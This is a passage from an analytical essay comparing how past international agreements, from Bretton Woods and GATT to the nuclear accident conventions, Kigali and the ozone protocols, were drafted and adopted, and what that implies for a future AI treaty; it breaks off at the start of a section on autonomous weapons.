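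Members of White's stabilisation fund paid gold, their own currencies and government securities into a pool. A country short of dollars could buy some from the fund with its own currency, and later reverse the exchange. The fund could supply only what members had contributed, so a creditor country could lose no more than its subscription.

That difference mattered to the United States because it expected to be the main creditor. Keynes's quotas came to about $26 billion, of which roughly $3 billion was American. If every other country had used its whole overdraft to buy American goods, the United States would have accumulated some $23 billion in bancor. White proposed a fund of at least $5 billion in total.

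| Point | Keynes | White | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Overdrafts in bancor | A pool of subscriptions | White's pool |
| Size | About $26 billion | At least $5 billion | $8.8 billion, including $2.75 billion from the United States |
| Who adjusts | Debtors and creditors both pay charges | Mainly debtors | Mainly debtors, though members may restrict dealings in a currency that the fund declares scarce |
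| Changing an exchange rate | Some freedom for countries with lasting deficits | Tight control by the fund | Changes of up to 10% without the fund's objection, larger ones to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium" |
| Access to credit | Largely automatic within the quota | Subject to the fund's judgement | Ambiguous wording, which the fund later read much as Washington wished |

White won on the structure because his government had the money. The United States held well over half of the world's official gold, and Congress would never have accepted an open-ended commitment to finance other countries' deficits. Britain depended on American wartime aid and expected to need a loan after the war. It won its main concession on exchange rates, where it could plausibly refuse to sign anything resembling the old gold standard.

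Keynes also liked the scarce-currency clause, which came from White's side. If the fund ran short of dollars, other members could limit their purchases from the United States, which would have put pressure on a country with a lasting surplus. The fund never invoked the clause, even during the severe dollar shortage of the late 1940s.

British and American officials agreed on the outline of the Fund in Washington in the autumn of 1943. In April 1944 they published the *Joint Statement by Experts on the Establishment of an International Monetary Fund*, which did not bind any government. In June White gathered a smaller group of delegations in Atlantic City to turn the principles into articles. Where they disagreed, they left competing versions for the full conference to decide between.

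The conference met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944, with 44 countries attending. White chaired the commission on the fund. Keynes chaired the one on the World Bank, which had received much less joint preparation; the British delegation had worked out its ideas for the bank on the ship to America. The conference finished both sets of articles in those three weeks. Negotiators can therefore finish quickly without thorough drafting beforehand when the main governments want a result.

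Smaller countries also had some effect here. Latin American governments obtained two guaranteed seats on the fund's board, and Mexico helped secure a promise that the bank would treat development projects and European reconstruction equitably. Countries argued bitterly over quotas because they determined both votes and access to credit. The Soviet Union negotiated its quota up to $1.2 billion but never joined.

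Despite all this preparation, the Bretton Woods conference ended in a rush. Keynes later complained that the delegates had signed before they could read a clean copy of the whole agreement.

The fund could begin once countries with 65% of the quotas had joined. With the Soviet Union outside, the rule gave the United States an effective veto over its creation:

(8.8 − 2.75 − 1.2) ÷ 8.8 = 55%.

All the other countries together would have fallen ten points short. Congress approved the agreements by large majorities in the summer of 1945. Parliament accepted them in December, alongside a $3.75 billion loan from the United States, and according to the United Nations they took effect on 27 December. When the governors first met, in Savannah the following March, the Americans insisted on putting both institutions in Washington, over Keynes's objections.

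An agreement can be ready on time and still fit the situation badly. Europe needed far more dollars than the International Monetary Fund could provide. Britain made the pound freely convertible in July 1947, as its American loan required, but had to stop after five weeks. The Marshall Plan, which was not part of the Bretton Woods agreement, then supplied about $13 billion. Most of western Europe did not restore convertibility until the end of 1958.

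### The trade organisation that came too late

Planners intended a third institution to handle trade. British and American officials discussed its principles during the war, but they disagreed about Britain's preferential tariffs for its empire, and no conference took place before the fighting ended. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American officials developed their policy on raw materials between 1943 and 1946. Formal work on a suggested charter for an International Trade Organization did not begin until October 1946, in London.

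Negotiations continued in New York, Geneva and finally Havana, where 53 countries signed the charter in March 1948. It covered tariffs, employment, investment, cartels and commodity agreements, with many exceptions for countries at different stages of development. President Truman waited until April 1949 to send it to Congress. Protectionists opposed it because it went too far, while some business groups that favoured free trade thought the exceptions had made it worthless. In December 1950 the administration announced that it would not ask Congress again. Most other countries had been waiting for the United States, and the charter never entered into force.

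A smaller agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), survived. At Geneva in 1947, 23 countries had negotiated tariff cuts and written a set of trade rules to protect those cuts until the organisation was ready. Governments applied GATT provisionally from January 1948 and promised to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. Truman could join without a new vote in Congress because it had already given him the authority to cut tariffs. The provisional arrangement lasted 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

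Timing was a large part of why the UN Charter succeeded and the trade charter failed. The Senate took a month to approve the UN Charter in 1945, when memories of the League's failure were powerful and the alliance still held. By 1949 Congress was concerned with the Soviet Union and with paying for European recovery. But the trade charter might have failed in 1945 as well, because it reached further into domestic economic policy than the monetary agreement did and threatened industries that could lobby against it.

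A more practical explanation for GATT's success is that it required little action from legislatures, because its drafters stayed within existing legal authority. Governments could do something similar with an AI agreement by limiting its first obligations to things their ministries can already do, such as sharing test results or warning each other about incidents.

### What an AI crisis would probably lack

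Pasvolsky and White worked inside governments. They saw confidential positions, knew what Congress might accept, and could give a draft to a minister or the president. White also chaired the commission that negotiated his own plan. The campaigners and researchers behind most draft AI treaties cannot arrange negotiations over them. This is the easiest gap to close, since a government could assign a small team to the work now. The State Department's group wrote its plan in only two weeks, but after years of study.

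An alliance would be much harder to create. In 1944 the great powers were fighting the same enemies and already had reasons to trust each other with some secrets. The United States and China are rivals in AI, and a crisis might lead each to blame the other. The Security Council's history is discouraging, because even a text written by wartime allies could not make them cooperate once they became rivals. A draft that relies on continuing goodwill between Washington and Beijing would repeat Hull's first assumption under worse conditions.

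The wartime agreements depended on American power, and the United States would have only part of that power in an AI crisis. Through its AI companies and its influence over the supply of advanced chips, it could offer or withhold something other countries want, as it did with dollars. That might be enough to bring in most of its allies. But China does not depend on American support as Britain did in 1944, and it could stay outside an AI agreement, as the Soviet Union stayed outside the International Monetary Fund. The fund could work without the Soviet Union, but limits on the most dangerous AI systems would be much weaker without China.

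Planners also had time during the war. Almost five years passed between the first studies in 1939 and Dumbarton Oaks, and another eight months before San Francisco. Governments expected the war to end and a settlement to follow, so they had a reason to assign staff and bargain over drafts while it was still being fought. After an AI disaster, leaders might want a text within weeks. People who expect such a disaster can use the years before it, but they must prepare without knowing when it will happen or what form it will take, and without the shared emergency that made wartime governments willing to negotiate.

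The planners of 1944 could also learn from the League of Nations. They could copy the statute of its court and correct its voting rule, and many of the officials had watched the League fail. AI has had no global regulator, so drafters have to borrow from treaties on other subjects, and they will discover some of their mistakes only when states begin to apply the text.

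## Treaty texts that were waiting when the moment came

The wartime planners wrote for governments that already wanted an agreement. A harder test of preparation is whether a text that officials write when political interest is low becomes useful after a later event. The clearest case is the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl, because readers can still compare the earlier texts with the treaties clause by clause.

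### Chernobyl and the two nuclear conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, monitors at a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 km away picked up the fallout, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

Advice for this situation already existed. In 1982 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, had asked experts how states could help each other after an accident. The work led to two IAEA documents. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) set out terms for sending aid, such as who directs a foreign team and who pays for it. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*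 (1985) covered warning neighbouring countries.

Neither document was binding. The IAEA offered the assistance guidelines as a model for bilateral or regional agreements, and noted that two states could also agree to them on the spot during an emergency. The Soviet Union was one of the 19 countries at the meetings on the 1985 guidelines, but it did not follow them a year later.

Both Cold War blocs quickly asked for something stronger. On 5 May the leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a convention on reporting accidents, and on 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an early-warning system. A week later the IAEA's board decided to convene government experts. According to the IAEA's record, the papers for the negotiations included working drafts of both agreements and the two sets of guidelines. The experts met for four weeks in July and August, and the IAEA's General Conference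 adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) built on guidelines from 1985, and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) built on guidelines from 1984.

| Subject | Guidelines | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | Releases that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same words |
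| Whom to warn | Neighbouring states, in practice those within the plant's emergency planning zone | Any state that the accident may physically affect, and the IAEA |
| What to report | Facility, time and nature of the accident, release, weather, protective measures, monitoring results | Nearly the same list, plus the known or assumed cause |
| Joint emergency planning | A full chapter, including exercises and evacuation across borders | Optional separate agreements |
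| Duty to send help | None | None, but a state must promptly answer a request |
| Control of foreign teams | The state that asked for help has overall control | Same |
| Cost of help | The state that asked for help pays, unless the two agree otherwise | The helper may work free of charge, and must consider the needs of developing countries |
| Claims for damage | The state that asked for help deals with them | Same, except for wilful misconduct, and any state may opt out |
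| Disputes | Arbitration if either side asks | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, and any state may opt out |

Much of the change was from "should" to "shall". Chernobyl also exposed a fault in the 1985 guidelines, whose practical test for a warning was whether the emergency planning zone around a plant crossed a border. Such zones usually reach tens of kilometres at most, so Moscow would not have had to warn Sweden or Poland. The negotiators dropped this test, along with advice that a neighbouring country should not normally take protective measures earlier or more strictly than the country where the accident happened.

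In other places, the treaties were weaker than the guidelines. The 1984 guidelines recommended that potential helpers and recipients write joint contingency plans. The assistance convention only requires states to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available. States could also join without accepting the detailed rules on legal immunity for foreign teams.

The duty to notify did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers declared separately that they would report them. Neither convention required anyone to make reactors safer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which addressed this, followed only in 1994.

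The conventions could take effect quickly because each needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signature alone. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. Their early entry into force was a limited achievement, since a treaty among three states does little and the United States did not ratify until 1988. The notification convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

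Chatham House says these talks succeeded because the IAEA offered a place to negotiate and the disaster revealed a danger to many countries that nobody could ignore. The guidelines also deserve some credit, because they supplied tested wording for dull but necessary matters, such as customs duties and the decontamination of borrowed equipment, that would otherwise have taken up much of a four-week meeting.

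### SARS and the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's binding rules on the spread of disease between countries. By the early 1990s they required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments often hid even these outbreaks because they feared losing trade and tourism. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, ordered a revision.

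A 1998 draft would have had countries report groups of symptoms, such as fever with bleeding, instead of named diseases. Trials in 21 countries went badly, and the WHO gave up the idea. By 2002 its staff were working on a different approach, in which governments would report any event that might become an international emergency and use a decision chart to judge which events qualified. After seven years of work, the WHO had a promising design but no text that governments were close to adopting.

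SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese authorities disclosed little until February 2003, and the WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. It then named affected areas and advised people not to travel there, though existing regulations gave it no clear authority to do so. The outbreak killed 774 people before it ended that July.

In May 2003, while SARS was still spreading, the Assembly set up a working group of governments to finish the revision. The WHO circulated a full draft in January 2004, and governments began negotiating over it that November. The Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005, 26 months after the global alert.

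The central idea of reporting events instead of listed diseases predated the outbreak, as did the WHO's practice of following news reports and other unofficial sources. SARS made it easier to write such practices into law, because governments had just seen the harm concealment could do. Under the 2005 regulations, the WHO can ask a government to verify an unofficial report and expect a first reply within 24 hours. Its Director-General can declare an international emergency even if the affected country objects, and can then issue temporary recommendations like those of 2003. SARS became one of four diseases that countries must always report.

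It is harder to tell how much time SARS saved. Eight years passed between the order to revise the regulations and the creation of the working group, and the revised regulations were adopted only two years later. But the new design was already taking shape in 2002, so the work might have sped up somewhat even without SARS.

The regulations were also easier to bring into force than most treaties. Under the WHO's constitution, they bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline, so governments did not need to ratify them one by one. They took effect in June 2007.

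Governments left out penalties for breaking the rules and an explicit duty to share virus samples. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a scheme for influenza alone, in which manufacturers that receive viruses sign contracts promising vaccines or other benefits in return. The same dispute over other pathogens was still unresolved when COVID-19 arrived.

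Many governments also failed to do what the regulations required. They had five years to build basic systems for detecting and responding to outbreaks, but only about a fifth reported having done so by the 2012 deadline.

### The Kigali Amendment

Chatham House's main example of a treaty text drafted in advance concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Industry adopted them to replace chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but many trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The protocol's parties agreed to cut them in Kigali in October 2016.

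Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in spring 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico formally submitted their own that September, seven years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment. This timeline broadly supports Chatham House's claim that a fully drafted, US-led amendment was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. Chatham House also says this led to a faster agreement on protecting the ozone layer, but the amendment's purpose was to limit global warming.

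The draft's sponsors revised and resubmitted it year after year, and the parties argued about it at their meetings. India, China and others long resisted formal negotiations, partly because they thought HFCs belonged in the UN climate talks. By 2015 India and the EU had submitted proposals of their own.

Like the North American proposal, the final agreement required a gradual reduction instead of a ban and gave developing countries a later timetable. Rich countries still had to cut their use by 85%, but by 2036 instead of 2033. Negotiators changed the baselines for measuring cuts. They also gave some developing countries, including India and several Gulf states, a slower timetable than the rest, and added an exemption for very hot climates.

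This became possible without a sudden crisis. Substitutes became available, and companies that sold them had reason to support restrictions. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and the Paris climate agreement of 2015 added momentum. Donors also promised money for countries that acted early. In November 2015 the parties finally agreed to work towards an amendment the following year, and they adopted it eleven months later.

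Kigali is therefore good evidence that a draft can remain useful for years if its sponsors keep revising it and can propose it at a regular meeting. It is not evidence about what happens in a crisis. The seven years of discussion may also have mattered more than the text, because they gave governments time to work out what they could accept.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its members did not agree to negotiate a new pandemic treaty until December 2021. They started without a draft, and the first full one appeared in February 2023. Negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, almost 64 months after the emergency was declared.

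The agreement does not yet bind any country, although the WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The annex has to set out how countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and how companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines in return. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, but governments left the mechanism for the exchange to be worked out later.

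A working group has been negotiating the annex since July 2025. It missed its first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave it another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The group is considering two designs. Under the African countries' proposal, countries that provide samples and raw data would keep control of them, and users would accept binding terms before getting access. The EU's proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several ways to obtain access.

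Both designs include binding contracts, but the parties disagree about when the obligations should begin and how much of the contracts to write now. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted complete draft contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full obligations from the earliest stage of research could slow development, burden small companies and encourage users to avoid the system. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September talks brought up contracts.

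If companies can download a virus's genetic sequence outside the system, poorer countries have little to bargain with. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan's delegate rejected this reasoning in November. The delegate argued that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return.

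Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September session ended without consensus on even the basic definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, though delegates described the mood as calm and saw positions moving closer. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, quotes an EU negotiator's warning that month that polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the whole agreement.

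The latest session ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex. Governments again committed to finishing it for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the first signature will come more than seven years after the emergency began.

COVID-19 also led governments to adopt amendments to the existing International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, almost a year before they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them.

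### Ready, or merely undemanding?

The time from crisis to adoption includes the months or years before governments decided to negotiate, so the table also gives the time from that decision to adoption. The table leaves out treaties that were already complete when a crisis came, such as the Terrorist Financing Convention of 1999.

| Agreement | Text that existed before | Months from crisis to adoption | Months from decision to negotiate to adoption | Strength of obligations |
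|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Two sets of non-binding guidelines | 5 | 4 | Light: warn others, share information, answer requests for help |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Older regulations, an abandoned draft and a new design | 26 | 24 | Moderate: report possible emergencies, build surveillance; no penalties |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Formal proposals from 2009 onwards | No crisis | 11 | Strong: cut HFCs by 80–85%, with later limits on trade with outsiders |
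| Amendments to the health regulations, 2024 | The 2005 regulations | 52 | 24 | Mostly light |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | No draft; the influenza scheme as a partial model | 64 | 42 | Mixed: the most demanding part is unfinished |

The agreement that governments adopted fastest had a ready text and also required very little of them. With so few cases, comparing whole agreements can't show which of these explains the speed. Comparing the parts of a single agreement is more informative, because they share the same crisis, negotiators and forum.

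In 1986 the guidelines' chapter on joint emergency planning was as ready as their list of facts to report, but governments made the list binding and left the planning optional. They also accepted some duties that weren't in the guidelines, such as telling the IAEA which experts they could lend. This suggests that how much a provision demanded of governments mattered more than whether its text was ready, though detailed joint planning also makes more sense between neighbours than in a worldwide treaty.

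Reactor safety fits the same pattern. The IAEA had been publishing detailed safety codes since the late 1970s, so negotiators had material to work from. After Chernobyl, countries still took eight years to agree on a binding convention, and it relies on national reports and review by other countries instead of making the codes compulsory.

The Pandemic Agreement is the most telling case. Governments started every part without a draft and finished most of them in 2025, but they are still arguing about the part that would require companies to give something up. The argument continues even though more than 80 states have proposed complete drafts and the influenza scheme has provided a working example of such contracts since 2011.

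Having text ready still seems to save time on clauses that few governments oppose. Without the guidelines, the nuclear negotiators would probably have needed several more months, and by then the pressure to agree might have weakened. Prepared text may also help with demanding rules once governments' interests have changed, as it did in the last eleven months before Kigali, but there is little sign here that it changes those interests.

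Like GATT's history, these cases support starting modestly on AI, with incident warnings first. Drafters could define which incidents a government must report, name contact points staffed at all hours and list the facts a warning must contain. Governments might adopt such a text within months of a serious accident. A limit on training compute would be more like the Kigali Amendment or the pandemic annex, because it would heavily burden a few powerful states and companies.

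Adopting the easy part first may also weaken the pressure for more demanding measures, because leaders can present a notification treaty as their answer to the disaster. The 1986 conventions ensured that other countries would hear about the next Chernobyl sooner, but did nothing to make it less likely.

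## Framework conventions: agree on the shell, fill it later

Governments sometimes deliberately adopt the easy part of an agreement first. States that cannot yet agree on firm limits sign a framework convention, which sets aims, institutions and procedures, and leave the limits to later treaties called protocols. This appeals to people preparing for an AI crisis because governments might accept the convention as a shell while still refusing any limits. After a crisis, they would have less left to negotiate.

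### What the first treaty contains

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas describe three kinds of clause that framework conventions normally have. Some state the objectives. Others commit the parties to broad action, such as taking "measures" or developing policies, and these duties are binding once the convention is in force, even though they are vague. The rest create bodies to keep the process going, mainly a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where member states meet regularly. Framework conventions usually also define their main terms, provide for scientific advice and set out how states adopt and amend protocols. The protocols contain the numbers, deadlines and detailed rules, and usually only parties to the convention can join them.

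States sign the first treaty more readily mainly because a vague duty requires little of them. A government that doubts the science can support research without agreeing to cut anything. Joining also gives it a seat in the later negotiations over firm rules. Most environmental negotiations work by consensus, which also helps because a text passes if nobody objects. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, points out that this treats indifference as agreement, so a draft can succeed without many enthusiasts.

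All this makes the convention easier to agree on, but not the protocols. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, warns that ordinary treaty law applies to both, so the framework form is not in itself easier to negotiate or more flexible than other treaties. States still have to negotiate, sign and ratify each protocol.

### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments began negotiating in 1982 and soon split. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted others to do the same. The European Community had capped its production capacity and wanted a cap for everyone, which would have left its own manufacturers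 plenty of room to increase production.

The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. The parties promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures". The conference also asked the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol, with 1987 as the target.

Eight weeks later, three British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a loss now known as the ozone hole. Formal talks on a protocol opened in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, less than 30 months after the convention.

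Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years. The parties also agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made staying out expensive. According to Gehring, only 25 of the 58 states at the conference signed at once, along with the European Community, but the signatories included most of the major polluters. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, just over three months after the convention did.

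People who know the negotiations well disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered, although the sequence looks ideal for the strategy of preparing early, with a framework in March, an alarm in May and binding cuts two years later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole did not drive the talks. Scientists had not yet established its cause and their models had not predicted it, so delegates worked from forecasts of slow, worldwide ozone loss. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole influenced delegates even though they kept it out of the formal discussion. In her account, it made precaution easier to defend by making the danger of waiting vivid.

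The dates give Benedick some support. Only a small group of scientists knew about the hole when governments chose 1987 as their target date. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, backed international limits in September 1986, when American companies expected new rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The strongest evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the hole came from research flights whose first results became public two weeks after the Montreal conference. Litfin's side can point out that governments could not agree on any cut in 1985 but accepted a 50% cut in 1987, without proof of what had caused the hole. Nobody can cleanly separate these influences, but the hole probably made the cuts deeper and the talks faster.

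The ozone hole's effect on policy is clearer after 1987. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists linked the hole to CFCs and also found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced its 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

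They could do this quickly because the Montreal Protocol lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals already on its list at one of their regular meetings. If they fail to reach consensus, a large majority is enough. Under the original rule, this meant two-thirds of the parties present, representing at least half of all the parties' consumption. The decision binds every party after six months, without ratification. In practice the parties have reached consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others can outvote it. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that states must ratify, which is why HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment.

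### Dying forests and a warming climate

The ozone negotiators had an earlier model, the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Sulphur from foreign power stations and factories was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. Gehring recounts that the Nordic countries first raised the problem with Britain in the 1960s, then tried the Council of Europe and the OECD. They succeeded only when they took it to a pan-European forum, where it became part of East–West politics.

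Britain and West Germany, both large sulphur emitters, opposed firm cuts, so the parties promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and gradually reduce it as far as possible. They also supported a network of monitoring stations, which let scientists estimate how much of one country's sulphur fell on another.

West Germans then became alarmed as the press warned, from 1981, that acid rain was killing their forests. Official surveys classed 8% of the forest area as damaged in 1982 and 34% in 1983, though the increase was partly due to a change in the surveyors' method. The government switched sides at a conference in Stockholm in June 1982. In July 1985, 21 states signed a protocol in Helsinki that required each of them to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

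The forests did not die as widely as people had feared, so this was partly a "perceived" crisis of the kind Friedman had in mind. The fear turned an important opponent into a supporter, and the convention gave the new majority a place to negotiate and data to work with. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out of the protocol but could not stop the others from adopting it. By 1993, the parties had together cut their emissions by more than half. Several had been planning large cuts anyway, so the protocol was responsible for only part of the reduction.

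The climate convention of 1992 has the same structure and a much worse record. Its objective is to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, but industrialised countries accepted only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they took on binding cuts averaging about 5%. The United States never ratified it, and China and other developing countries had no limits. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers almost every country, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

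| Framework convention | First protocol that limited what states could do | From adoption of the convention to adoption of the protocol | From entry into force of the convention to that of the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 1979 | Sulphur, 1985 | 5 years 8 months | 4½ years |
| Ozone, 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | 2½ years | 3 months |
| Climate, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | 5 years 7 months | 11 years |
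| Biodiversity, 1992 | Cartagena (trade in genetically modified organisms), 2000 | 7 years 8 months | Almost 10 years |

Governments took about as long to write the first sulphur protocol as they did to write Kyoto, but Kyoto was harder to bring into force. The sulphur protocol needed only 16 ratifications, while Kyoto needed 55, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out, Kyoto could not take effect without Russia.

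Cost explains more of the difference in results than legal design does. Filters on power stations and substitutes for CFCs were affordable, while replacing fossil fuels meant rebuilding most of the energy system. But the climate convention's procedures made matters worse, because its parties have never agreed on voting rules and take their main decisions by consensus, which lets a few countries hold up the rest. Villalobos and Maas cite research attributing part of the delay in cutting emissions to the convention's lack of concrete obligations. This is plausible but hard to show, because the United States refused binding targets in 1992, and the alternative may have been a treaty without the largest emitter.

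### Two designs for AI

The most detailed framework proposal for AI is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It proposes a convention with three goals: sharing the benefits of AI worldwide, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about how far to develop it. The convention itself would create little more than a conference of the parties, so that states could agree on it quickly. Nine possible protocols would follow, on subjects such as access to AI, concentration of power, manipulation and military use.

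They would start with a protocol on AI safety, because the possible harm is so large, might come within a few years, and threatens every country. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Negligible risk to global public safety: no common international restrictions.
- Manageable risk: everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence. Governments can issue the licences themselves but must follow common standards.
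- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system, so that competition does not tempt anyone to neglect safety.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist.

A political council would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would estimate how much each type of system poses. An agency would set standards and check compliance. The protocol would also establish the laboratory and a body to settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, though it should eventually apply everywhere.

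Cass-Beggs and colleagues designed the tiers for an uncertain future. If AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, almost everything stays in the lower two tiers and the laboratory has little to do. If capabilities grow quickly and nobody can reliably control the systems, the assessments would change, and the same rules would then move the most advanced work into the laboratory or stop it altogether.

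This approach relies heavily on the assessments. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear plants as a model for setting a limit. Regulators typically require a plant's chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year, but no one can calculate a comparable figure for a new AI model. Where scientists disagree, the proposal would have regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate. If, to use invented numbers, estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, regulators would have to act on one in a hundred. That could put a system in the prohibited tier largely because experts know so little about it. Supporters would say this is the purpose of the rule, since it gives developers a reason to improve the science, but a government whose companies lead the field would probably see it as a ban by default.

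Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that rivalry between states makes AI development more secretive and tolerant of risk, that much of the technology for tracking computing power isn't ready, and that it is unclear why a leading state would join bodies that limit its own investment. They still want governments to adopt the convention and the first protocol as soon as possible instead of waiting for a disaster, partly because a government surprised by an AI crisis might respond with ill-considered or counterproductive measures.

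Villalobos and Maas are more interested in whether a framework is the right kind of treaty. They compare it with a "piecemeal" approach, in which states negotiate separate, detailed treaties on narrower subjects. They fear that the piecemeal approach would produce two rival systems. One, led by the United States, would concentrate on model safety without slowing American companies. The other, perhaps led by China, would offer developing countries a larger share of the benefits. A single framework could cover both safety and the sharing of benefits, and keep both groups in the same negotiations.

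They also see value in delaying the detailed rules. Regulators face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new and its effects are unclear, and much harder once they are obvious. Detailed rules written under pressure could be wrong, and multilateral treaties are very difficult to amend. With a framework, states can set up institutions early and write specific rules when they know more.

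Against this, Villalobos and Maas set several objections:

- AI may cause harm too soon, or too irreversibly, for states to begin with vague duties.
- Governments may treat the minimum as all they have to do.
- Some states may ratify the convention and refuse every protocol.
- A weak treaty may give the impression that AI is under control and draw attention away from better solutions.
- As Matz-Lück argues in work they cite, needing a framework is already a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

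They favour a hybrid, in which states would write firm obligations into the convention wherever they already agree and leave the rest to protocols. For example, the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules on shipments, and a separate protocol on liability followed ten years later. An AI convention could, from the start, ban a few especially dangerous types of system and have an institution verify compliance. It could also list the protocols that states must negotiate, with deadlines, and reserve some markets or AI benefits for countries that comply.

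The hybrid is a better design than a bare framework, but it depends on agreement that may not exist. As evidence of common ground, Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to growing support for banning some uses. They suggest several possible bans, including one on highly advanced systems capable of long-range planning. Governments that voted for the resolutions have not accepted anything like that ban, and several of their companies are trying to build such systems. Deadlines don't guarantee agreement either, as the Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex shows.

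### Autonomous weapons in November 2026

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already provides a framework for one kind of AI rule. It restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and each of its five protocols covers a type of weapon. In 1995, for example, the parties added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, which armies did not yet widely use. States have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, under the convention for more than ten years.

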